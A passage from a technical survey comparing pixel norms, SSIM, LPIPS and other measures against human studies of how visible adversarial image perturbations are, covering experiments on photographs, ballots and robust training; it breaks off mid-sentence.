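Sen and colleagues tested the hypothesis that some p in this family matches human vision. If it does, every photograph x₀ has a threshold r(x₀) such that

$$\text{a typical viewer notices the change} \iff \|x-x_0\|_p \ge r(x_0).$$

The threshold may differ between photographs, since noise may be easier to see in some than in others. But it must be the same for every kind of change to one photograph. If a viewer only just notices two different changes to a picture of a panda, both must have the same p-norm.

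Checking one value of p after another would never rule out all of them. The researchers therefore built perturbations that change s coordinates by the same amount a, for which

$$\|\delta\|_p = a\,s^{1/p}.$$

If two perturbations change the same number of coordinates, and each changes all of its coordinates by a single amount a, their Lp norms are equal only when a is equal. This holds for every p above zero. If an Lp norm determined whether people notice a change, they would start to notice both perturbations at the same a, so a single pair with different thresholds is enough to reject every p above zero. The L0 count, which is the number of changed coordinates, stays the same as a grows, so it can't explain why people overlook a change at a small a and see it at a larger one.

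### The experiment

The photographs showed a panda, a macaw and a cat. Each measured 299 by 299 pixels, which makes 268,203 coordinates. In eight of the ten directions, the chosen coordinates all moved by the same number of levels on the 0-to-255 scale. Dark values rose and bright values fell, so a could reach 128 without any value leaving the scale. These eight directions changed:

- one red value at the centre, or one at a random position
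- 288 red values scattered over the picture
- 288 red values around the animal's eyes
- all three colours of 96 scattered pixels, again 288 values
- all three colours of a central block of 8 by 12 pixels, also 288 values
- all three colours of a central square of 101 by 101 pixels, or 30,603 values
- every value in the picture

The other two directions came from attacks on Inception-v3, one using the fast gradient sign method and one using PGD.

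Participants saw the original image first and pressed an arrow key to strengthen the change one step at a time. They submitted the image once it looked just noticeably different. They could step back, even all the way to the original, and could give up if they still saw no difference at 128 levels. Nobody told them what kind of change to expect.

Sen and colleagues recruited 68 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Four of the 34 trials were traps, in which the picture stayed the same until step 20 and then suddenly became very noisy. The researchers excluded anyone who answered outside steps 18 to 22 on any trap, which left 42 people.

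This procedure lets each participant decide how sure to be before answering. Vision researchers often avoid this by forcing a choice. In *Assessing invariance to affine transformations in image quality metrics* (2024), for example, five observers saw each distorted image beside its original and had to pick the distorted one, so an observer who saw no difference would be right half the time by guessing. Sen and colleagues' thresholds may be somewhat higher or lower than a forced choice would give. Comparisons between the ten directions are more reliable, because the same 42 people judged all of them.

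### Equal changes, unequal thresholds

In the decisive comparison, which used the cat image, people noticed the change to 288 scattered red values at a median of 62 levels, but noticed the change to 288 red values around the eyes at a median of 37. A difference that large would be very unlikely if the two sets of thresholds had the same distribution (p-value 0.0000095). Both perturbations changed the same number of coordinates, so no p-norm can account for the difference.

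Sen and colleagues suspected that people notice changes around the eyes sooner because they look there. But the altered values around the eyes were also closer together than the scattered ones, so the experiment can't separate the effect of attention from that of clustering. Texture may matter too. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) notes that changes are more visible on flat areas than on textured ones, and uses a map that estimates the smallest visible difference at each pixel. Whatever the cause, visibility depends on where a change falls, which p-norms don't measure.

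The panda gave a similar result. People noticed a change to the red values of 288 scattered pixels at 57.5 levels, but they noticed a change to all three colours of 96 scattered pixels at 31 levels. Both perturbations changed 288 values, so the difference came from whether they changed only red or all three colours.

The study also tested each of the familiar norms separately. L∞ failed to predict visibility on the cat, where people noticed the 8-by-12 block at a median of 35 levels and the 101-by-101 square at 12. If the largest change determined visibility, the two thresholds would match. L2 failed on the macaw, with median thresholds of about 1,049 for the PGD direction and 4,402 for the change to the whole picture. L1 failed on the panda by a much wider margin.

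Three other measures did no better. The earth mover's distance measures how much brightness values must shift to turn one image's histogram into the other's. On the cat, it was far larger for a just-noticeable change to the whole picture than for other just-noticeable changes. SSIM gave different values for the whole-picture change and the sign-gradient change to the panda. The third measure was the distance between the responses of Inception-v3's last hidden layer to the two images. On the macaw, the median distance was 1.8 for the scattered red values and 13.6 for PGD. The larger distance for PGD is unsurprising, since PGD is designed to disturb that network's responses.

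No measure worked as an exact rule, but some came closer than others. Sen and colleagues divided each just-noticeable distance by the measure's distance between the original photograph and a black image, then calculated the standard deviation over all participants and directions, which was smallest for the 3-norm. This score favours measures that give tiny values for sparse changes, because it divides by the photograph's distance from black and not by the average threshold. It also leaves out trials in which people gave up.

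### The panda thresholds under four norms

Sen and colleagues published medians for the panda that allow a more direct comparison. The table converts five of them into each norm, on the 0-to-255 scale. The paper gives the L1 medians for the 96 scattered pixels and the sign-gradient change, and the other conversions are calculated from the published data.

| Change to the panda | Values changed | L∞ | L1 | L2 | L3 |
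|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered, red only | 288 | 57.5 | 16,560 | 976 | 380 |
| Scattered, all three colours | 288 | 31 | 8,928 | 526 | 205 |
| Central square | 30,603 | 6 | 183,618 | 1,050 | 188 |
| Whole picture | 268,203 | 9.5 | 2,547,929 | 4,920 | 613 |
| Sign-gradient attack | about 268,203 | about 4 | 1,068,581 | about 2,070 | about 258 |
| Largest divided by smallest | | 14 | 285 | 9 | 3.3 |

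The sign-gradient figure of 4 levels is the attack's L1 threshold divided by the number of coordinates, since the attack changes practically all of them by the same amount. A norm that matched human perception would give this attack and the 96 scattered pixels the same threshold. Instead, the two thresholds differ by a factor of about 120 in L1, 8 in L∞, 4 in L2 and 1.25 in L3, so for this pair L1 fits perception much worse than L∞ does.

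L∞ and L1 also err in opposite directions. Suppose the limit under each norm is just large enough to allow the sign-gradient change. The L∞ limit would then let the 288 scattered values move by only 4 levels, although people did not notice the change until it reached 31. The L1 limit would let them move by about 3,700 levels, far more than the scale allows, so it would not restrict them at all. L2 would allow 122 levels and L3 about 39.

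This supports half of Sharma and Chen's argument from their digits. L∞ is too strict on sparse changes, because a few pixels can change a lot before anyone notices. But replacing it with L1 overcorrects, at least on this photograph.

The value of p that makes the two panda thresholds equal is

$$p = \frac{\ln(268{,}203/288)}{\ln(31/4)} \approx 3.3,$$

and the same calculation for the block and the square on the cat gives 4.4. Both are nearer to 3 than to 1 or 2. The factor of 1.25 is less precise than it looks, though. The sign-gradient image could only change in whole levels, and a threshold of 3 or 5 instead of 4 would have made the factor 0.94 or 1.6.

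Even L3 leaves much unexplained. The sign-gradient attack and the whole-picture change both alter practically every value, yet people noticed the attack at about 4 levels and the whole-picture change at about 9.5. The whole-picture change moves every value towards mid-grey, which lowers the contrast evenly, while the attack adds fine noise. People also noticed the change to the central square at 6 levels, lower than for the whole picture, although under every p-norm changing more values by the same amount should be easier to see. Sen and colleagues suggest that the square's edge stood out against the black-and-white fur.

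### The same test applied to the elastic net

Sen and colleagues did not test the elastic-net penalty, but their main result rejects it too. For a perturbation that changes s coordinates by a, the penalty is

$$\beta\|\delta\|_1 + \|\delta\|_2^2 = s\,(\beta a + a^2).$$

The penalty depends only on s and a, so two perturbations with the same s have the same penalty only if a is the same. On the cat, the penalty at the threshold was higher for the scattered values than for the eyes by a factor between 1.7 (if the L1 term dominates) and 2.8 (if the squared term does), so no choice of β makes the two equal. Any measure that depends only on the sizes of the changes, not their positions, fails for the same reason.

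The penalty is least accurate as an approximation when the L1 term is strong. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the penalties for the two panda changes differ by a factor of 16 at β = 0.001, where the squared term dominates, and by a factor of 63 at β = 0.1. When β is set to 0.001, EAD's updates in effect apply a weight of at least 0.1. At that weight, a limit high enough to allow the sign-gradient change would also allow the 288 scattered values to go all the way to black or white.

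The 3-norm also offers a rough way to compare the images that Chen and colleagues made in 2017. They did not report it, but the norms they did report confine it to a range:

$$\frac{\|\delta\|_2^4}{\|\delta\|_1} \;\le\; \|\delta\|_3^3 \;\le\; \|\delta\|_2^2\,\|\delta\|_\infty .$$

Their ImageNet averages put the 3-norm, on the 0-to-255 scale, between 26 and 63 for the C&W attack, between 71 and 89 for the iterative L∞ attack, and between 113 and 213 for EAD with the elastic-net rule. The 3-norm best fitted the responses of Sen and colleagues' participants, and by that measure EAD's photographs would be the easiest of the three to tell from the originals. They might still escape notice, because the panda thresholds run from 188 to 613. This estimate treats averages over 100 images as if they described a single image and relies on a norm fitted to three photographs, so only an experiment with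 EAD's images could confirm the order.

### Detection rates at 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255

Sen and colleagues let people strengthen a change until they saw it. More recent studies fixed the L∞ budget and counted how many people noticed.

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, ran the largest of these, with 330 participants. Each person viewed ten bird photographs in five versions, the original and attacks at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, and judged the 50 images one at a time as perturbed or not. People almost always missed the faintest changes, but they identified most of the altered images at 4/255 and more than 80% at 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that images at 8/255 may be too easy to spot to count as successful attacks.

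By contrast, *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower rates. Its attack, M-Attack-V2, alters pictures so that AI systems describe something that isn't there. Participants labelled 25 altered and 25 clean images, and flagged 27.4% of the altered ones at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255.

*An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (Xu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) tests perturbations meant to protect photographs of faces from people who want to train an image generator on them. Twenty-six volunteers saw each altered face beside its original and said whether the first was perturbed, the second was, or both were the same. They picked the altered image 35% of the time at 4/255, 60.8% at 8/255 and 88.3% at 16/255.

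In the smallest study, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026, *Latent Transfer Attack*) showed eight participants one image at a time and asked whether each was original or modified. LTA, the attack the paper introduces, penalises changes larger than 16/255 but does not forbid them. Participants correctly identified 81% of its images as modified.

| Study | Participants | Task | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
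|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redgrave and Czajka | 330 | Single bird photographs | most | over 80% | not tested |
| Xu and colleagues | 26 | Altered face beside the original | 35% | 60.8% | 88.3% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 10 groups | Single photographs | not tested | 27.4% | 42% |
| Shaar and colleagues | 8 | Single photographs | not tested | not tested | 81% |

### Why the rates disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how willing people were to say "altered". Zhao and colleagues' participants were cautious. In the 16/255 test, they flagged 42% of the altered images and only 2% of the clean ones. This is better than guessing by coin toss, which would flag about half of each.

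Signal detection theory corrects for this caution. It assumes that viewers form an impression of how altered each image looks, and say "altered" when that impression passes a personal cut-off. If the impressions follow bell curves of equal width for clean and altered images, the distance between the curves is

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F),$$

where H is the share of altered images flagged, F is the share of clean images flagged, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The same viewers, forced to pick the altered image from a pair, should be right with probability Φ(d′/√2).

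For Zhao and colleagues' 16/255 test, H = 0.42 and F = 0.02 give d′ = 1.85 and a predicted accuracy of 90% if participants had seen pairs. At 8/255, where participants flagged 6.9% of the clean images, d′ is 0.88 and the predicted accuracy is 73%. For LTA, with 8.5% of clean images flagged, the prediction is 94%. The face study's volunteers, who did see pairs, scored 88.3% at 16/255 and 60.8% at 8/255. The two studies used different images and attacks, so the agreement at 16/255 may be partly luck, but it suggests that 42% and 88.3% may reflect much the same ability to see a change.

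The option to answer "the same" may explain some of the gap at 8/255. Xu and colleagues counted that answer as an error, because every pair contained an altered image. They also treat the 35% score at 4/255 as chance, since guessing among three possible answers would give about 33%. But someone who saw no difference and said so every time would score 0%. Their results do not separate people who answered "the same" from people who picked the wrong image, so some volunteers may have seen a difference even at 4/255.

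Expectations also affect whether people report a change. Four out of five images in the bird study were altered, compared with half in Zhao and colleagues' study, and people who keep finding changes may become more willing to report them. Redgrave and Czajka's participants also saw five versions of each bird, so they could compare them from memory. Before starting, they saw examples of images altered at 8/255 and 1/255, so they knew what to look for.

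Inattentive participants push detection rates the other way. Sen and colleagues excluded 38% of their participants for failing the trap trials, whereas the face study, Zhao and colleagues and Shaar and colleagues describe no such checks. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier human studies of adversarial images for omitting attention checks, participant screening and calculations of the sample size needed. Their protocol also tests participants for colour blindness and understanding of the task. It counts altered images as imperceptible only if their average ratings fall within a set tolerance of those for real photographs. This is stricter than failing to find a difference, because a small study can easily miss one. In their study of 346 people, none of the six attacks met this standard, though these attacks had no pixel-norm limit.

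### Four attacks at the same limit

Some attacks make much more noticeable changes than others, even with the same budget and viewers. In a second study by Zhao and colleagues, ten participants each saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, all at 16/255. The researchers told them that exactly half were perturbed and asked them to select the 20 that looked most perturbed. All 40 were perturbed, so the percentages below compare the attacks with each other and do not measure how often people would detect them. The table also gives the average size of each attack's changes, converted to the 0-to-255 scale. The mean change is the L1 norm divided by the number of coordinates, and the root mean square is the L2 norm divided by the square root of that number.

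| Attack | Mean change | Root mean square | Selected as perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 13.8 | 14.5 | 84% |
| SSA-CWA | 15.3 | 15.6 | 54% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 9.9 | 11.2 | 32% |
| M-Attack | 7.9 | 9.4 | 30% |

The L∞ limit can't explain any of these differences, because it was the same for all four attacks. The L1 and L2 sizes explain some of them, since the two attacks with the smallest changes were also the two that people selected least. But SSA-CWA makes larger changes than AnyAttack on both measures, so the elastic-net penalty ranks it as more distorted for any β, while participants selected AnyAttack far more often (84% against 54%). The study is small, with ten participants and ten images per attack, but that gap is wide.

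The eight-person study also found large differences between attacks. Participants flagged 88.5% of the images from an attack called P2FA, but only 43% of those from DiffAttack, which alters pictures with an image-generating model. Shaar and colleagues call their results a "directional signal" because so few people took part.

These comparisons help explain why Zhao and colleagues' main detection rates were low. M-Attack-V2's average change is smaller than its limit allows, at about 10 levels when the limit is 16 and about 6 when the limit is 8.

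### What six experts accepted on printed ballots

*Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (Kamal, Eada and colleagues, 2026) examines attacks on models that read the bubbles on paper ballots. Each bubble is a greyscale image of 40 by 50 pixels. The researchers printed adversarial bubbles at six strengths for each attack and each of four models. Six US election-security experts then set visibility limits for L∞, L1 and L2 by choosing the strengths they considered undetectable.

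The experts' most common choices were 16/255 for L∞, 20 for L1 and 2 for L2, and Kamal and colleagues used these as their limits for imperceptible noise. Individual choices varied widely with the model under attack. The table gives the median choice for each model, with the range in brackets.

| Model attacked | L∞, in levels | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT, a transformer | 6 (4–8) | 4 (2–4) | 2.5 (1–4) |
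| ResNet-20 | 16 (16–32) | 20 (8–20) | 2 (2–4) |
| VGG-16 | 24 (8–32) | 8 (4–20) | 2 (2–4) |
| Linear classifier | 16 (8–16) | 20 (8–20) | 3 (1–5) |

For the images made against CaiT, no expert chose an L∞ limit above 8/255 or an L1 limit above 4. The general limits of 16/255 and 20 are therefore at least two and five times any expert's choice for that model. Kamal and colleagues say their limits are cautious because the average choices were larger, but the average L1 choice was 12.25, which is below their limit of 20.

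If a norm tracked visibility well, the experts would have chosen similar limits for all four models. The median limits vary by a factor of five under L1, four under L∞ and 1.5 under L2. Part of L2's advantage may come from the strengths they could choose from, which were closer together for L2 (1, 2, 3 and 5 at the low end) than for L1 (2, 4, 8 and 20). Six people are also too few to rank the norms reliably.

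The general limits can also be compared with one another. A perturbation that changes all 2,000 pixels by 16/255 has an L1 norm of 125 and an L2 norm of 2.8. An unmarked bubble is mostly white paper, which can only get darker, so a real attack probably changes fewer pixels. If it changes half of them, the norms are 63 and 2.0. The experts' L2 limit of 2 is close to both L2 norms, but their L1 limit of 20 is only about a third to a sixth of the L1 norms. As with the panda, L1 exaggerates how visible a faint, widespread change is compared with a concentrated one. The numbers apply only to print, since a printer can blur or lose faint changes that would show on a screen.

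## Perceptual measures compared with the elastic net

The elastic-net penalty is the same wherever in the image a change falls, which is one reason it cannot predict what people notice. SSIM and LPIPS depend on position, so an attacker who wants images that look close to the originals could limit one of them directly. In *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks*, Hameed and György (2021) did this with SSIM and compared the results with EAD on networks trained to resist attack.

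### An attack limited by SSIM

Their attack changes an image until the network misclassifies it, while trying to keep SSIM above a threshold. SSIM is awkward to optimise as a whole, so they split it into two factors, S₁ for brightness and S₂ for contrast and structure together, and set a minimum for each. For an original x and an altered image y = x + δ, the second condition is

$$S_2 = 1 - \frac{\|(y-\mu_y)-(x-\mu_x)\|_2^2}{\|x-\mu_x\|_2^2+\|y-\mu_y\|_2^2+C_2} \;\ge\; \zeta_2 ,$$

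where μ is an image's mean pixel value and C₂ is a small constant. Splitting SSIM helps because the images that meet either minimum form a convex set, at least within a region that the attack also enforces. A blend of two acceptable images is then acceptable too.

The attack adds a weighted penalty for each condition to the misclassification loss. Each weight rises while the image violates its condition and falls towards zero while the image satisfies it. The penalties do not guarantee that the final image meets both conditions. Hameed and György also tried a version called SSIM_E, which starts from EAD's finished image instead of the original.

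The formula is close to a norm. Its numerator is the squared L2 norm of the perturbation after subtracting the perturbation's average, and its denominator mostly measures the contrast of the two images. A minimum value of S₂ therefore sets an L2 limit that grows with contrast, so each image has its own threshold, as Sharif and colleagues suggested. For a CIFAR-10 photograph whose pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.2, the minimum of 0.99 that Hameed and György chose allows an L2 norm of about 1.6, three times the RobustBench limit.

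This formula covers the whole image, while standard SSIM averages over small windows. The paper's scores seem to come from the windowed version. It reports an SSIM of 0.39 for a handwritten 3 that EAD changed by an L2 distance of 2.69, whereas the whole-image formula would give about 0.95 for a digit of typical contrast.

The choice matters a lot on MNIST, where most of the image is black. A single speck of brightness 0.5 lowers the score of an otherwise black 11-by-11-pixel window from 1 to about 0.26, but it lowers the score only to about 0.99 in a window that a bright stroke crosses. EAD tends to leave isolated specks, so windowed SSIM gives its digits low scores even when they are easy to read.

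### Success rates and SSIM scores

Hameed and György ran EAD with the nine-round search from 2017, at κ = 0 and β = 0.01. Their MNIST network was adversarially trained at 0.3, and PGD within that limit fooled it on only 7% of digits. For CIFAR-10 they attacked three robust networks: the one from Mądry's group, one trained with a variant that takes less computation, called free adversarial training, and one trained with feature scattering, which builds its training examples by disturbing the network's internal features.

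| Measurement | EAD | SSIM attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, success rate | 100% | almost 100% |
| MNIST, lowest SSIM of any image | 0.39 or less | above 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10, success on Mądry's network and the free-training network | below 100% | 100% |
| Feature scattering, successful images with SSIM below 0.7 | 4.5% | 0.65% |
| Feature scattering, success with SSIM of at least 0.9 | about 70% | about 90% |

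The last row follows from the reported gap of 20 percentage points, which Hameed and György describe as a relative improvement of almost 30%.

On MNIST, the SSIM attack's advantage is limited to the worst images. When Hameed and György counted only images with an SSIM of at least 0.8, EAD and both SSIM attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time. At stricter thresholds, EAD did somewhat better than the plain SSIM attack, though SSIM_E did best. The plain attack likely trails EAD because nothing in it pushes SSIM higher once the image meets the two minimums, whereas EAD keeps shrinking the perturbation.

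The advantage is clearer on CIFAR-10, especially against feature scattering. EAD's failures on the other two networks are odd for an attack with no limit on distortion. Its search probably got stuck.

### Is SSIM a fair judge?

Hameed and György conclude that their attacks give "better perceptual quality" than EAD. They judged quality by SSIM and by looking at the images, without asking other people to rate them. Most of the pictures they compare are each attack's lowest-scoring images, so they don't show typical quality.

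Scoring by SSIM favours an attack that optimises SSIM, just as scoring by L1 distance favours EAD. The selection of images adds to this advantage. Each attack produces several successful candidates per image. The SSIM attack keeps the one with the highest SSIM, while EAD keeps the one with the lowest elastic-net penalty. For PGD on CIFAR-10, Hameed and György found that keeping the successful step with the highest SSIM, instead of the last step, raised the success rate by 6 to 11 points at a minimum SSIM of 0.8. They did not report results for EAD with the same selection.

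The choice of β may also have hurt EAD's results. In the 2017 MNIST tests, EAD's L2 distance and peak change were both smaller at β = 0.001, so a smaller β would probably have produced fainter specks and perhaps higher SSIM scores.

The handwritten 3 is more persuasive than the averages. Starting from EAD's image, SSIM_E found another successful adversarial image with almost the same L1, L2 and L∞ distances but an SSIM of 0.58. At β = 0.01, the elastic-net penalties of the two images are 7.35 and 7.24. Hameed and György found EAD's digit nearly unrecognisable and the other easy to read. If other viewers agree, the penalty does not distinguish a nearly unrecognisable digit from a readable one, even for an image that EAD produced.

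A change can be visible even when the SSIM is high. On CIFAR-10, Hameed and György could still see changes in images that scored at least 0.95.

### Ratings of 360 attacked photographs

Human ratings can test SSIM without favouring either attack. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019), Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues attacked 12 ImageNet photographs with six methods, including PGD and the C&W attack, at five strengths each. Eighteen people saw each altered photograph beside its original and rated the damage from "imperceptible" to "very annoying". The table shows how closely some of the measures' rankings of the images matched the ranking by average rating, where 1 is perfect agreement.

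| Measure | Rank correlation with ratings |
|---|---|
| MAD (most apparent distortion) | 0.973 |
| L2 | 0.958 |
| PSNR | 0.958 |
| SSIM | 0.939 |
| L0 count | 0.915 |
| L∞ | 0.645 |

MAD combines a model for barely visible distortion with one for obvious distortion. PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) is a rescaled logarithm of the L2 distance, so it ranks images of the same size exactly as L2 does.

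Fezza and colleagues conclude that the norms are unsuitable and that purpose-built measures should replace them. Their results support this for L∞, which did worst of the 18 measures they tested. But L2 ranked the images slightly better than SSIM. SSIM did better only on a second test, which fitted a curve from each measure to the ratings and gave correlations of 0.936 for SSIM and 0.914 for L2.

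The results from Fezza and colleagues are some of the best human evidence for the squared L2 term of the elastic-net penalty, but the study did not test L1, and its distortions ranged from invisible to severe. Over such a wide range, most measures of total change will rank images roughly correctly, whereas telling apart two faint perturbations is much harder.

### An attack limited by LPIPS

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used LPIPS to set the limit. If φ(x) is the list of a network's internal responses to an image, rescaled so that each layer counts fairly, an altered image x̃ is allowed when

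$$d(x,\tilde{x}) = \|\phi(x)-\phi(\tilde{x})\|_2 \le \varepsilon .$$

They left out the LPIPS weights, which are usually fitted to human judgements. The responses can come from the network under attack or from a separate one. They used a separate AlexNet for testing.

They built two attacks within this limit. Perceptual PGD (PPGD) works in steps, like ordinary PGD. If J describes how the LPIPS network's responses change with each pixel, and g is the gradient of the classifier's loss, the best small step has the direction

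$$\delta^* \propto (J^\top J)^{-1} g .$$

The inverse makes the attack's step large wherever a change raises the loss but barely affects the LPIPS network's responses. The other attack, the Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA), resembles the C&W attack. It maximises the classifier's loss minus a penalty that applies once LPIPS exceeds ε, and it repeats the search with a heavier penalty if the resulting image exceeds the limit.

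Laidlaw and colleagues tested what people notice with participants recruited on Mechanical Turk. In each trial, participants saw two images for one second each, with a quarter-second blank between them, and said whether they were the same or different. Altered pairs showed an ImageNet photograph and its altered version in random order. Participants called identical pairs "different" 4.1% of the time. The table gives the share of altered pairs that they called "different", with about 1,000 answers planned for each limit.

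| Attack | Small limit | Medium limit | Large limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ at 2, 4 and 8 levels | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| L2 at 600, 1,200 and 2,400 levels | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| Changes to JPEG coefficients | 6% | 16% | 51% |
| Small spatial warps | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| Recolouring | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| PPGD at LPIPS 0.25, 0.5 and 1 | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| LPA at LPIPS 0.25, 0.5 and 1 | 14% | 27% | 45% |

Laidlaw and colleagues then compared these rates with each attack's average distance from the originals. The correlation was 0.94 for LPIPS based on AlexNet. LPIPS did better than L2 even when it used a network with random weights. They did not report the correlation for L1 or L∞.

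The 0.94 describes averages for 21 combinations of attack and limit, so it doesn't show that LPIPS can predict whether a person will notice the change in a particular photograph. In the last two rows, people noticed LPA's changes three times as often as PPGD's at the same LPIPS limit of 0.5. Unless PPGD's changes stayed well below that limit, a fixed LPIPS limit does not determine how visible a change is. Laidlaw and colleagues call LPA's images imperceptible at this limit, but participants called 27% of them different, well above the rate for identical pairs.

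### Training within an LPIPS limit

When the five other kinds of attack were about equally visible, their LPIPS distances were fairly similar, whereas their L2 and L∞ distances varied enormously. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore reasoned that training a network within one LPIPS limit might protect it against all five. Their method, perceptual adversarial training, generates the training examples with a faster version of LPA.

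The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, at the medium limits. The "all five" column counts an image as correct only if the network withstood the L∞, L2, JPEG, warping and recolouring attacks.

| Training | Unaltered | L∞ | L2 | All five | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L∞ | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| L2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
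| LPIPS from the trained network | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 32.5% | 2.4% |
| LPIPS from AlexNet | 75.7% | 46.8% | 41.0% | 25.5% | 1.6% |

Although their training included none of the five attacks, the LPIPS-trained networks withstood the combination more than twice as often as any other network in the test. But both were less accurate than the L∞-trained network on unaltered images and under the L∞ attack.

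On CIFAR-10, the best LPIPS-trained network scored 27.8% against the combined test's four attacks. A network trained on whichever of the four attacks did the most damage at each step scored 21.4%, and training it took four times as long. But the LPIPS-trained network got only 71.6% of unaltered images right, compared with 94.8% for an ordinary network.

LPA reduced the accuracy of each of these networks to below 10% on CIFAR-10 and below 3% on ImageNet-100, so none of them is robust across the whole LPIPS limit. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test EAD or any other sparse attack, so we don't know whether LPIPS training helps against a few large pixel changes.

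### How SSIM and LPIPS fail

Sen and colleagues had found that SSIM gave different scores to changes that people only just noticed. Sharif and colleagues give plainer counterexamples, including photographs of two different animals that had an SSIM of 0.89, while one of those photographs and a noisy copy of itself scored only 0.77. When they swapped the faces of the actors Judi Dench and Daniel Craig in a picture, the score was 0.95, compared with 0.87 for added noise. SSIM therefore ranked a different subject as closer to the original than the same subject with noise. It also fell to 0.36 for the CIFAR-10 horse that other researchers had slightly rotated and shifted. A high SSIM is neither necessary nor sufficient for similarity, the same fault that Sharif and colleagues found in the norms.

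An attacker can fool LPIPS in the same way as a classifier, a weakness that pixel norms lack. Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, started with 12,227 sets of three images, each containing an original and two distorted copies, where all the human raters had agreed on which copy was closer to the original. They then perturbed the closer copy until a measure ranked it as the more distant one. This worked against every measure they tested, including LPIPS. In one example, a PGD perturbation with a root mean square of about two levels reversed LPIPS's ranking. Changing a single pixel sometimes reversed a ranking too, and examples made against LPIPS also fooled other measures.

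These attacks make the LPIPS distance between similar images too large, so a limit on LPIPS would wrongly exclude some harmless changes. An attacker working within an LPIPS limit benefits from the opposite error, which LPA exploits by searching for damaging changes that have a small LPIPS distance.

### Making learned distances harder to fool

Several groups have tried to make learned distances more robust. *R-LPIPS* (2023) uses adversarial training to set LPIPS's layer weights and leaves the underlying network unchanged. The resulting metric withstands PGD better than the original but has no guarantee of robustness. *LipSim* (2023) provides a guarantee for perturbations within an L2 limit. The version with the strongest guarantees agreed with people's choices 83% of the time on unaltered images. The share of choices it could guarantee fell from 65% to 44% and then 21% as the perturbation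 limit grew.

Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, point out that both methods lose accuracy on unaltered images. They avoided this loss by starting with CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and adversarially training its image encoder within an L∞ limit of 4/255. They then took people's judgments of which of two images was closer to a reference, and measured how often the chosen image also had the network output closer to the reference's.

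| Test images | Ordinary CLIP | Under attack | Robust CLIP | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIGHTS, similar scenes and objects | 85.1% | 0.0% | 91.1% | 71.8% |
| BAPPS, distorted patches | 69.1% | 0.0% | 74.1% | 20.3% |

The attacks here changed the reference image by up to 4/255. Robust training improved agreement with people even without an attack, so training within an L∞ limit can produce a good perceptual distance even though L∞ itself is a poor one. The improvement is less useful for judging adversarial perturbations than the NIGHTS row suggests. NIGHTS tests similarity in pose, colour and layout, while BAPPS covers blur, noise and similar damage. On BAPPS, the robust version under attack still scored far below the 50% expected from guessing.

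### Fifteen measures against human ratings

Fazlija and colleagues, the group behind SCOOTER, ran the broadest recent test of existing measures. They compared 15 measures, including SSIM and LPIPS, with people's ratings of how real or modified each adversarial image looked. The images came from six attacks, three that recoloured photographs and three that altered them with image-generating models. No measure tracked the ratings across all six attacks.

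| Attack | Best measure | Its rank correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| SemAdv (recolouring) | TOPIQ | 0.459 |
| NCF (recolouring) | PSNR | 0.149 |
| cAdv (recolouring) | PieAPP | 0.169 |
| DiffAttack (generative) | TOPIQ | 0.267 |
| AdvPP (generative) | TOPIQ | 0.097 |
| ACA (generative) | TOPIQ | 0.135 |

TOPIQ and PieAPP are learned measures of image quality. SSIM had the lowest correlation of all 15 for SemAdv, at 0.071.

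These correlations are far below the 0.94 that Fezza and colleagues found for SSIM, partly because the task was harder. Fazlija and colleagues compared images within one attack, where distortion strength varies less. Their participants also judged whether an image looked modified, rather than how much it differed from an original, so a natural-looking colour change could seem unmodified to them but still score badly on every measure.

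The small number of ratings per image may have lowered some of the correlations. Participants gave 17,300 ratings to about 5,600 adversarial images, or roughly three per image, and averages of three ratings are noisy. But this can't explain all of the low correlations, because AdvPP's images had about ten ratings each, the most of any attack, and the best correlation for them was still only 0.097.

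No study appears to have both scored EAD's images with SSIM, LPIPS or a similar measure and collected human ratings of them. Hameed and György computed SSIM for EAD but did not collect ratings. Fezza and colleagues collected ratings and included the C&W attack, but not EAD. Neither Laidlaw and colleagues nor Fazlija and colleagues showed people a sparse attack, so even the measures that did well in those studies have not been tested against human judgments of the isolated, high-contrast changes that EAD makes.

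## Adding a peak limit back to L1 attacks

An L1 limit restricts the total change to an image but lets an attack put most of that change into a few pixels. An attacker who wants to avoid such concentrated changes could also obey an L∞ limit. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (October 2026), Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat measured how much less successful L1 attacks are when no single coordinate may change by much. If the attacks lose little success, the near-total pixel changes that Sharma and Chen accepted in EAD's digits may be mostly avoidable.

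### The joint limit

For an image x with D coordinates between 0 and 1, the study allows every perturbation in the set

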